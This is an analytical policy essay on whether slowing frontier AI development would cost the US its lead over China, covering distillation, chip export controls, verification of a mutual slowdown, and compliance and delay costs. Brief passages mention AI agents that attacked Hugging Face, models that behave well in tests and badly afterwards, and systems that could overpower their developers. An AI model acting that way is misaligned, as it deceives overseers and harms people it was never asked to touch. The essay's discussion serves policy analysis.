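First impressions of a new model can be misleading. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, a speaker on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) said the gap was much smaller than people had thought and that Mythos-level capability might be "around the corner" for China. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the latest frontier models on cyber tasks. A lead of six to nine months fits most of this evidence.

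### What a waiting period would use up

Amodei's proposed waiting period would last 60 to 90 days. Even if all research stopped for 90 days and China kept its present speed, a four-month lead would shrink to one month, an eight-month lead to five and a twelve-month lead to nine. So a single waiting period would not put China ahead under any of the estimates above.

The real loss would be smaller because research would continue with the older model, but the loss would recur with each new generation. The next table shows how many waits would use up each lead, counting a month as 30 days and again assuming that China's speed doesn't change.

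| Length of wait | How much the new model would speed up research | Days lost per wait | 4-month lead | 8-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | By 25 percent | 12 | 10 waits | 20 waits | 30 waits |
| 60 days | Twice as fast | 30 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 90 days | By 25 percent | 18 | 7 | 14 | 20 |
| 90 days | Twice as fast | 45 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 90 days | All research stops during the wait | 90 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

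If a new generation came every six months and each doubled the speed of research, 90-day waits would use up a four-month lead in a little over a year and an eight-month lead in about two and a half years. The total delay that Gould and Bostock estimate for 60-day waits would use up a four-month lead, or about half of an eight-month one.

The geopolitical argument is therefore fairly weak against the waiting period but much stronger against the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain for safety research, which is longer than nearly every estimate of the American lead. The United States could delay that long and stay ahead only if its lead is much larger than it looks, or if slowing American developers also slowed Chinese ones.

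Trump's own estimate of the US lead weakens his case against any slowdown. He told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" because it is well ahead. But a country that leads by a year or more is less likely to lose its lead by delaying a few months than a country that leads by four months.

### How much of China's progress is copied

The calculation above assumes that Chinese developers would keep their speed whatever American developers did. ChinaTalk disputes this, comparing Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They learn from published research, buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, and sometimes steal secrets. They also use distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one.

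The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation shortens the American lead over China by about six and a half months. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. ChinaTalk thinks the other kinds of copying shorten the lead further.

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence of distillation, though it is an interested party. In February it reported 16 million exchanges by Chinese companies trying to copy its models, about 13 million of them by MiniMax. In September it reported a campaign by Alibaba involving 151 million exchanges. By contrast, a memo from Fudan University (2026) argues that Washington's aim in the dispute is to keep access to frontier AI and the competition around it in line with American interests.

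American companies now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its countermeasures have cut the data that distillers can collect by 90 to 99 percent. But resellers still offer access to Claude in China, and when a model writes software, customers can see its code and the actions it takes. A Chinese developer can train on both. ChinaTalk believes China has copied most heavily in software work, which also matters most for automating AI research.

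If copying is still easy, the American lead is short, but a slowdown will also slow Chinese developers by giving them less to copy. If the new defences against copying work, Chinese developers will no longer slow down with American ones, but the lead should grow towards 13 months. The United States is most at risk in between, if Chinese laboratories have already copied enough to continue by themselves and the lead hasn't yet grown. A long slowdown could also let them reach the frontier and then advance it with their own chips, although thezvi argues that America's advantage is even larger in advancing the frontier than in reaching it.

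Amodei's waiting period would not apply to customers, so a Chinese laboratory with access through a reseller could use a new model for its own research before Anthropic was allowed to. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring companies to verify their customers' identities during the wait, or by delaying general release for the same period.

### Slower training or later release

A rule that delays only public release would shrink the lead less, because the developer can keep using the model to build its successor. Suppose that copying American models moves Chinese developers forward by six months, and that American companies must hold back each new model for an extra six months. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers would then lose about six months of newer models to learn from. The true gap would stay about the same and might even widen.

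With a seven-month lead and a six-month hold on releases, the American models available to American customers would be only about a month ahead of Chinese ones. Newspapers would probably report that China had nearly caught up, and American companies would lose some sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of that money would go to Chinese companies.

Limits on training shorten the American lead, but by less than their size suggests. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months and every doubling counts equally, each doubling is worth a little over three months, so American laboratories could give up half of their computing power and lose about three months of their lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a higher estimate, in which a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. By that estimate, halving computing power would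 shorten the lead by about four to seven months.

Lawmakers can delay releases and preserve the lead over China, but only limits on training or on automated research could slow recursive self-improvement, and those limits would shrink that lead.

### China's rules and its aims

Chinese developers already face rules that American ones don't. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if their services could influence public opinion. In practice, a large chatbot needs official clearance before it launches. But the rules exempt models that a company uses only in-house, and a main purpose is political control of the models' output. The rules can delay a release in China without limiting training.

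The Chinese government has not had to decide what to do about a Chinese model with Mythos's hacking skills. A ChinaTalk article discusses whether Xi Jinping would license such a model, lock it down or "let it rip". Open release would be the riskiest choice for China too, because criminals could use the model to attack the software that runs Chinese hospitals, banks and power grids.

China may also have a different goal. Astral Codex Ten describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China accepts being one or two years behind in models, spends about ten years catching up in chips, and meanwhile uses AI in factories, robots and weapons. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) also argues that the word "race" oversimplifies what the two countries want, and says China leads in physical AI, such as robots. If China follows this strategy, it has less reason to rush toward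 superintelligence when the US slows down. But its strategy could change, and trying to take the lead will become more tempting as Chinese companies get closer to the frontier.

The first public reaction in China to pacing was hostile. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay an attempt to "curb" China's AI development and preserve American hegemony, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That reading is easy to understand, because Amodei also wants to tighten export controls at the same time.

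### Chips

Export controls are the main way the United States could slow China without China's consent. Amodei wants to keep them in place during any slowdown and supports three bills to tighten them. But for most of 2026, the Trump administration loosened the controls on physical chips. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent.

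None of those chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has placed few orders because it wants to build its own chips, though he thinks it is "many years behind" on them. So the licences have done much less to close the gap than one would expect from their number. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that in November Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips", but warned that it would make its own if America sold it none.

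Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the best American chips, but they could apparently still rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of AI chips as a result. The Commerce Department closed most of this loophole with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

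Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers American chips that someone else uses to train a model for a Chinese company. Without that clause, a company could have avoided the rule by having a foreign partner train the model and hand it over.

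A court could still weaken the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, and that it had backed a bill to give itself this authority. Congress may settle the matter, as members want to add chip restrictions to the yearly defence bill and House leaders of both parties support the idea. Under one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, Chinese companies could never buy the most advanced chips or rent time on them abroad.

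If the rule holds and China's own chips stay well behind, these controls could let American developers slow down for longer before Chinese developers caught up. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress recommend extending the lead for this reason. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with colleagues, adds that a longer lead would give the United States more leverage in negotiations. But a longer lead could also persuade Chinese officials that any agreement was meant to keep their country in second place.

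### The dialogue that began in September

China might also slow down by agreement. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two sides, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

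On 10 November Bessent said he wanted to discuss, among other things, how to evaluate advanced models before release and how to keep them under human control. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet. If AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company, American officials could use such a channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. But the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

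The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI "under human control". The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

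None of these steps limits how fast either country trains models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Still, the talks weaken the claim that China would never consider restraint. China's leader has publicly endorsed human control of AI, and no American government has yet offered him a mutual slowdown.

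### Which outcome would be worse?

Even if slowing did raise the chance of a Chinese lead, it could be the better choice. Suppose it reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by Δ*d* and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by Δ*c*. If *e* is how bad a Chinese lead would be compared with a catastrophe, slowing is worthwhile when

Δ*d* > *e* × Δ*c*.

Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be half as bad as a catastrophe, and that slowing makes such a lead 10 percentage points more likely, should support slowing if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than 5 points. If they think a Chinese lead would be only a tenth as bad (*e* = 0.1), a cut of more than 1 point is enough. *e* is close to what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity in their race model. The reduction in risk, Δ*d*, must include disasters caused by Chinese developers, since slowing a careful American company adds little safety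 if a careless Chinese one then takes the lead.

Nobody has measured these quantities, so people arguing about the third premise mostly compare scenarios. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang agree that a rival with superintelligence could threaten every other state's survival, but they oppose a crash US programme to build it first because a rival that saw itself losing would have good reason to sabotage the project. It might start with spying and cyberattacks and, in the worst case, bomb data centres. They expect this threat to deter all sides from a bid for dominance and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They still want the United States to compete in chips and ordinary uses of AI, and to keep dangerous models from terrorists.

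Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. If the technology brings decisive military power, racing to get it first could provoke the war the race was supposed to prevent. The winner might also lose control of the system, or use it to overturn democracy at home. They therefore think the United States and China would be better off cooperating.

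To keep countries from racing, Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on the threat of sabotage, while Katzke and Futerman rely on an agreement. Sabotage needs no treaty, but each country would have to see how far along the other was and judge when to strike, and a mistake could start a war. That is a good reason to prefer an agreement if inspectors can verify it. Both papers weaken the third premise, because winning the race does not make the United States safe in either one.

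*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, argues that there is little evidence that the Chinese state is trying to reach superintelligence first, and that American talk of a race could create one by convincing Chinese leaders that they have to compete. This argument is stronger for the Chinese government than for Chinese companies. DeepSeek openly aims to build AI as capable as people, and Z.ai's co-founder promised in June to match Mythos within months. A race between companies can cause governments many of the same problems, even if neither government planned it.

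### Checking a mutual slowdown

An agreement would need some way to catch cheating. The chips and electricity that large training runs need make them hard to hide completely. A workable system would probably have to do four things:

1. Each country declares its large data centres and how many advanced chips they hold.
2. Inspectors look for undeclared ones, using satellite images, power use and records of chip sales.
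3. Inspectors check what the declared chips are doing.
4. If they find a violation, the other country may resume its own work.

The hardest technical problem is checking what the chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and an inspector could repeat small parts of the run to see whether they produce the saved snapshots. The inspector could then confirm how much computing power the run used without the developer having to publish the model. Fist and Khan want governments to develop such tools now, before they need them.

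Some of the technology could come from export controls. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills Amodei supports, would require advanced chips to include a way to confirm their location. Nvidia already plans to make some overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are. But Chinese regulators summoned the company in 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in chips it sold there, so they may not welcome American tracking devices for arms control. Those devices would also not cover chips made in China.

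A cap on training compute would be much easier to verify than a waiting period. Inspectors could check a cap mostly by counting and monitoring chips. To check a waiting period, they would have to know which model a company's researchers were using for which task. That would require access to internal records in both countries, much like that of Amodei's embedded evaluators, and Chinese and American companies would both fear that the inspectors were stealing their secrets.

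The country in the lead can accept less certainty that the other is complying with an agreement. If American developers are eight months ahead and inspectors take three months to discover a secret Chinese training run, the United States could resume work with about five months of its lead left. If they are only four months ahead, it would have about one month left. The United States could therefore take a bigger risk on an imperfect agreement today than after Chinese developers had caught up.

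## What guardrails cost in innovation

Slowing American developers would have drawbacks even if China had no AI industry. Critics of regulation usually group these together as lost innovation, but there are at least four kinds, and they affect different people. Developers have to pay for compliance, mostly for lawyers, auditors and tests. Delays make customers wait longer for products. Rules can also prevent some companies and products from ever existing, a loss that is hard to measure because there is no record of them to count. Finally, rules can redirect research, which is a loss only if the new research is worth less than the research it replaces.

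A rule may impose a small burden of one kind and a large burden of another. A 90-day hold delays a release but requires very little paperwork, while a yearly audit doesn't delay releases but could deter a small company that can't afford the auditor.

California's SB 53 has been in force for only 11 months, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January, so the best measurements of how regulation affects innovation come from older laws on other subjects.

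### Privacy law and the missing apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, made companies get consent for much of their use of personal data and gave people the right to see and delete it. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps normally disappeared from the store each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the law took effect. The number of apps in the store fell by about a third during 2018, and the rate at which new apps arrived then fell by 47 percent.

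The fall in new apps matters more than the loss of a million apps that hardly anyone used, because developers can't tell in advance which of their ideas will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as sharply as the number of new apps overall. Using these results in a model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the law would eventually reduce consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32 percent.

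The study has no control group, because GDPR covers anyone who handles the data of people in the EU, which gave developers everywhere a reason to react. In the year after it took effect, 42 percent of apps by EU developers left the store, while the rates for six countries outside the EU ranged from 38 to 50 percent. Either the law affected developers in India and Japan about as much as those in Germany, or something else was causing apps to leave.

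Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, attribute the loss of apps from Google's store to Google itself. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it soon began its first big removal of outdated and low-quality apps. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, about two months before GDPR applied. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store shrank by only about a tenth.

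Google's clearance is a serious objection to the figure for apps that left, but a weaker one to the figure for new apps, because new apps also fell by half in Apple's store. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The law probably did prevent many new apps, even if Google's clearance caused most of the million deletions.

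The result applies poorly to frontier developers. Many apps earn so little that a few days of legal work can wipe out the profit, whereas a company that has spent more than $100 million training a model won't abandon it over the cost of a safety report. The result applies much better to small companies that build products on someone else's model. A law that covered them could eliminate many cheap experiments, including a few that would have become valuable.

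#### Money for European start-ups

Investors also reacted to GDPR. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared investment in young European technology companies with investment in the United States and the rest of the world, before and after the law. Europe fell behind in both the number of deals and the money raised, especially for newer companies, those that relied on data and those that sold to consumers. According to INFORMS, the paper's publisher, the data came from two databases of venture deals and ended almost a year after GDPR took effect.

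A press release on PR Newswire puts the drop at 26 percent in monthly deals and 34 percent in the average amount raised per deal. The institute that issued the release opposed rules of this kind, and the 2018 working paper by Jia, Jin and Wagman acknowledges support from a group called Data Catalyst. Those connections are a reason to check the paper's method, which is better than the app study's because it has a comparison group.

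Comparing Europe with America may exaggerate the loss, however. If an investor moved $10 million from a Berlin start-up to one in Boston, the gap between the two would widen by $20 million, even though total investment stayed the same. Europe would still lose the money, so the study is better evidence about where companies grow than about how much innovation the world loses. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) later found that American investors were also the lead or sole investor in fewer European deals, which means a start-up can lose an experienced backer as well as cash.

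Investors have shown no such reluctance towards the largest American AI companies. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to UA.News, after nearly 11 months under SB 53. But Anthropic was already one of the leaders, so a better test would be whether investors still back a new company that wants to train its first frontier model. Nobody has published a good study of that.

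### French companies with 49 employees

A rule that applies only above a certain company size gives companies a reason to stay below that size. French labour law imposes many duties on companies once they reach 50 employees. Using records of French companies, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) found in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* that the share of companies that innovated dropped sharply just below this threshold. Companies normally innovate more when demand for their products rises, but those just under 50 employees responded much less, presumably because success would have pushed them over the threshold.

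Aghion and colleagues then fitted a model to the data and estimated that the rules lowered innovation across the French economy by about 5.4 percent, which hurt people as much as a 2.2 percent cut in consumption would have. Four-fifths of the decline in innovation came from companies doing less research and the rest from fewer new companies and a shift towards smaller ones, so a study that counted only missing start-ups would have overlooked most of it.

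But the rules reduced only incremental innovation, meaning improvements to existing technology. Aghion and colleagues explain that a company willing to risk the extra duties would rather "swing for the fence" than end up with 51 employees and a small improvement. The rules also turned research towards technology that replaces workers. In a summary of their results, the three economists warn against concluding that the regulations are all bad, because the study measured the costs without weighing them against benefits such as job security.

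The American state laws have a similar threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, which could create the French problem on a larger scale. If a developer keeps 10 percent of its revenue as profit and must spend $5 million a year once it crosses the threshold, it needs another $50 million in revenue to cover the new cost. It would make more money at $499 million in revenue than anywhere between $500 million and about $550 million.

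A successful AI developer would hardly notice the $500 million revenue threshold. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose by 1,089 percent in 2025 to $4.59 billion, which puts the 2024 figure at about $386 million. A company growing that fast gets from $500 million to $550 million in about two weeks. The laws also use revenue from the previous calendar year, so the company could be far past the threshold before the heavier duties began. A developer with slow growth and a small profit would have more reason to stay below the threshold, but it is less likely to be at the frontier.

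A threshold based on computing power gives developers an incentive to avoid it by training strong models with less computing power. Some of that research would benefit everyone by making AI cheaper, but the research would also produce capable models that the law doesn't cover.

The rule is meant to redirect some research. Amodei is moving at least 100 people to safety projects, about 2 percent of Anthropic's staff, which Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts at roughly 5,300. Anthropic loses their work on other projects, but calling that a loss of innovation assumes they will discover nothing worthwhile about safety.

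### Where stricter testing made products better

The three studies above measure only the losses from regulation. Matthew Grennan and Robert Town also considered the benefits in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), a study of coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. European regulators required much less testing of new stents than American regulators did. European patients therefore got new stents sooner, but their doctors knew less about which ones worked.

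Grennan and Town used the difference to estimate what testing was worth. More testing delays a good stent and makes it more expensive to develop, but it also keeps doctors from using a bad one. Even counting the delay, they couldn't distinguish the American requirements from the level that would produce the greatest total benefit, and they found that Europe, where the requirements were looser, would gain from more testing.

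A frontier AI model is harder to test than a stent. Doctors know what a failed stent looks like and can follow patients for years, while a model may behave well in a test and badly afterwards. A faulty stent also harms mainly the patient, whereas a model can harm people who never use it. The study supports requiring tests where they give reliable information, but it is disputed whether they do for the most dangerous AI capabilities.

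Delays also depend on how clearly the regulator explains what it wants. Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first medical device of a new type waited about seven months, or 34 percent, longer for American approval than the ones that followed. New technology wasn't the main reason, and waits fell considerably once the regulator had published objective guidelines for that type of device. If Congress gives an agency power to block models before anyone has written the criteria, the first developer to reach a new capability will probably wait longest, and smaller companies are least able to withstand the delay.

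The evidence that disclosure improves quality is weaker. In 1998 Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning then fell by 20 percent. Daniel Ho and colleagues reexamined the case in 2019 with better data and could not confirm the fall. A large salmonella outbreak had raised admissions across southern California before the grades began, so admissions would have fallen anyway. SB 53 relies heavily on published reports, which most people find harder to understand than a letter grade.

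### What compliance costs an AI developer

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the best-known official estimate for an AI law, put the cost of compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average "high-risk" system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to have the system checked. These figures are for products such as hiring software. The Council and the European Parliament added rules for general-purpose models later, so the figures are almost no use for estimating what OpenAI or Google must spend.

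The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the act, used the research behind the assessment to predict that the act would cost €31 billion over five years. Some of the original researchers replied that the centre had applied the costs far too widely. The Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to count as high-risk, and companies that already documented and tested their systems would have less to add. The two sides used similar costs per system and disagreed mostly about how many systems would incur them.

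Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for SB 53 or the RAISE Act. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) reviews SB 53 a year after it passed and describes it as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. If California also asked developers what they spent on compliance, legislators would have evidence about costs too.

One of the few published cost figures comes from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used $400,000 in tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for their models, on credits that OpenAI paid for. Staff and lawyers would have added to that. A yearly audit of a whole company would presumably cost more than an inquiry into one incident, so $5 million is a reasonable figure for an example, but only a guess.

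| Developer's annual revenue | Share taken by $5 million a year | Heavier duties under the state laws? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | No |
| $100 million | 5% | No |
| $500 million | 1% | From just above this line |
| $4.59 billion (Anthropic, 2025) | 0.1% | Yes |
| $68 billion (Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 over a full year) | 0.007% | Yes |

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $5 million about every 40 minutes. The state laws exempt the companies in the first two rows from the framework and the audit. If those companies had to pay these fixed costs, David Sacks would be right to complain that only big laboratories can absorb them.

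The federal discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act also set its threshold at $500 million in revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft required an audit by a licensed auditor every six months and allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. If two audits doubled the yearly bill to $10 million, a developer at the threshold would pay 2 percent of its revenue, which would annoy investors but not keep a serious competitor out. The daily fines are a bigger worry for a company of that size, since a single year-long violation could cost $365 million.

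Revenue is an imperfect measure of size in this industry. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring without selling anything. Such a company could easily afford an audit, but the revenue test would exempt it however dangerous its models were. Legislators could close this gap by also counting money raised or spent on computing.

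#### A lower line, and borrowed models

Sacks has a better case against the draft bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which he attributes to Anthropic. A rough calculation shows how many more companies that line could reach. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. If it rents for $2 an hour, the cost is:

- 10²⁶ operations: about 69 million chip-hours, or $140 million
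- 10²⁵ operations: about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million

Any company that trains a model from scratch above the higher threshold has already spent about 28 times the assumed compliance cost of $5 million a year. Above the lower threshold, that annual cost could be more than a third of the cost of training, which would matter a lot to a start-up. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier version of New York's law that covered models only if their computing cost more than $100 million, which is consistent with the estimate for the higher threshold.

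Cheaper chips will lower both figures. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Unless legislators raise the compute threshold, small companies will increasingly depend on the revenue test for protection.

A start-up that modifies an open-weight model has spent neither amount. Someone else paid for the original training, and the start-up may have spent only a few thousand dollars on further training. California's law counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning, so on a strict reading, a start-up that fine-tunes a model above 10²⁶ operations becomes a frontier developer. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*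 (2026) defines the term as anyone who has "trained or initiated the training of" such a model, which could be read to include or exclude fine-tuning.

Even on the strict reading, a start-up with revenue below $500 million would not need a safety framework or quarterly risk summaries. It would have to publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents and tell employees about their whistleblower rights. That might take a few weeks of someone's time, which is still a nuisance for a company of six people.

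The European test is clearer. It generally exempts a modifier that uses no more than a third of the original model's computing power. For a model at the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a third would cost about $4.6 million at the prices above, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Congress could copy that test. Without it or a revenue test, a 10²⁵ threshold could impose compliance costs on a small company that hardly changed the model's risk.

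### What six weeks or 90 days would cost

Delay can cost a frontier developer far more than compliance does. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express, or about $184 million a day. If it held back a new model, it would lose only the extra revenue that model would have brought in, because customers would go on paying for the old one.

The table assumes that third-quarter revenue is the starting point, that the new model would raise it by the stated share immediately, and that nobody leaves for good.

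| Extra revenue from the new model | Six weeks' delay | 90 days' delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.8 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 25% | $1.9 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 50% | $3.9 billion | $8.3 billion |

The last row is close to an upper limit, since Anthropic's total revenue growth from all causes was 47 percent between the second and third quarters. But even the smallest figure is about 150 times the assumed $5 million for compliance. The lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue, because the company would save the cost of running the new model.

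Postponing a training run could also cost a developer money by leaving chips idle. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, in the first nine months of the year, which implies a total of nearly $19 billion, or $69 million a day. If the delay left a tenth of that capacity unused for six weeks, it would waste about $290 million. A company short of computing power would more likely use the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments, as Anthropic is doing.

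These calculations apply to some rules much better than others. A compulsory 30-day review before release would cause a smaller loss than the first column shows, and possibly none if it overlapped with the company's own tests. Amodei's waiting period wouldn't delay the new model's release. But if that model would have doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would delay later models by about six weeks, so the first column would be a fair guide to the loss.

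That is a major disadvantage for a company that depends on automating its own research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't automate its research. Amodei writes in his essay that Anthropic has given up revenue for its mission many times, but he doesn't say how much.

#### Who pays when everyone waits

The table leaves out customers who switch to a rival and stay there. Anthropic's results suggest that losing such customers can matter. Its revenue grew by about 144 percent from the first quarter to the second and by 47 percent from the second to the third. The slowdown happened largely, according to thezvi, because Anthropic's models were less useful than its rivals' for a period. Summer holidays may also have contributed, and growth of 144 percent a quarter couldn't have lasted long.

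A law that made every developer wait would remove most of that danger, because customers would have no newer model to switch to. But it would be worse for users than one developer waiting alone. If only Anthropic holds back a model, a programmer who wants something better can buy it from Google, whereas if every company holds back, the programmer has to wait.

The loss to users from a delay depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose Anthropic's customers would pay 10 percent more for it and would get twice that amount in value. A six-week delay would then leave them about $0.8 billion worse off, on top of the company's own lost revenue. The loss would be much more serious if the model led to a medical treatment that saved 10,000 lives a year. About 1,150 people would die because of a six-week delay, and about 2,500 because of a 90-day delay. These death estimates assume that researchers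 couldn't have found the treatment with an existing model and that patients would get it later by the full length of the delay.

Europeans have already had to wait for several AI products. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after the Irish data protection authority raised questions. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones, and blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next image-processing Llama models from the EU, citing an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. None of these delays came from the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which didn't apply until August 2025. They are better evidence about the effects of privacy and competition law, and the companies that blamed regulation were also lobbying against it.

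Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline for four weeks in the spring of 2023, creating something closer to an experiment. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work that programmers in Italy and other European countries posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. In their first paper, which covered about 8,000 programmers, they found that Italian output fell by around half for two working days, then recovered as people found ways around the block. When they repeated the analysis with more than 36,000 programmers, they found that less experienced ones had briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones had become less productive at routine tasks. A similar study of a delayed release would be far more useful, because the models of 2023 were much weaker than today's and losing a tool is different from waiting for a better one.

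## What a slower pace would buy

A delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer. If every developer waited a year and did no safety work, the same dangerous models would arrive a year later, and people would go without the benefits in the meantime.

Amodei rejected the pause proposed in 2023 because he thought models were then too weak to teach researchers much. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He would also use the time gained by a slower pace for public debate about how society wants to use AI. In Part 2, he adds that he never saw AI risk as a roll of dice with fixed odds, since developers and governments can change the odds.

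People disagree about how much a year or two of slowing would reduce the risk. thezvi reads Amodei as believing that competent work and moderate caution are enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing. He doesn't expect researchers to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence within a year or two, even with AI's help.

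### Four uses for the time

Each use of the time needs a different kind of delay. The last two columns of the table below are a judgment about how each would probably work.

| Use of the time | What has to wait | Could it happen without a delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research on current models | Training or use of a more capable model | Yes, but the results may come too late for the next model |
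| Securing model weights | Training of the model that thieves would want | Partly |
| Patching software | Public release | Hardly, because defenders need the new model before attackers get it |
| Training auditors and building tests | Whatever the auditors will check | Mostly, if governments start early |

A month of alignment research probably achieves more now than it did in 2023, because AI can do some of the work. In the experiment that Noahpinion described, Anthropic's models outperformed two human researchers on a problem where a score showed whether an idea had worked. Many alignment problems have no such score, such as predicting whether a model that behaves well today would still do so once it could overpower its developers. AI may speed up work on those problems much less.

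Security has to come early, because a pause doesn't constrain someone who steals a model's weights. Anthropic used part of its six-week delay for security work. The 18,000 security issues it fixed suggest that much needed fixing, though the total doesn't show how many were serious.

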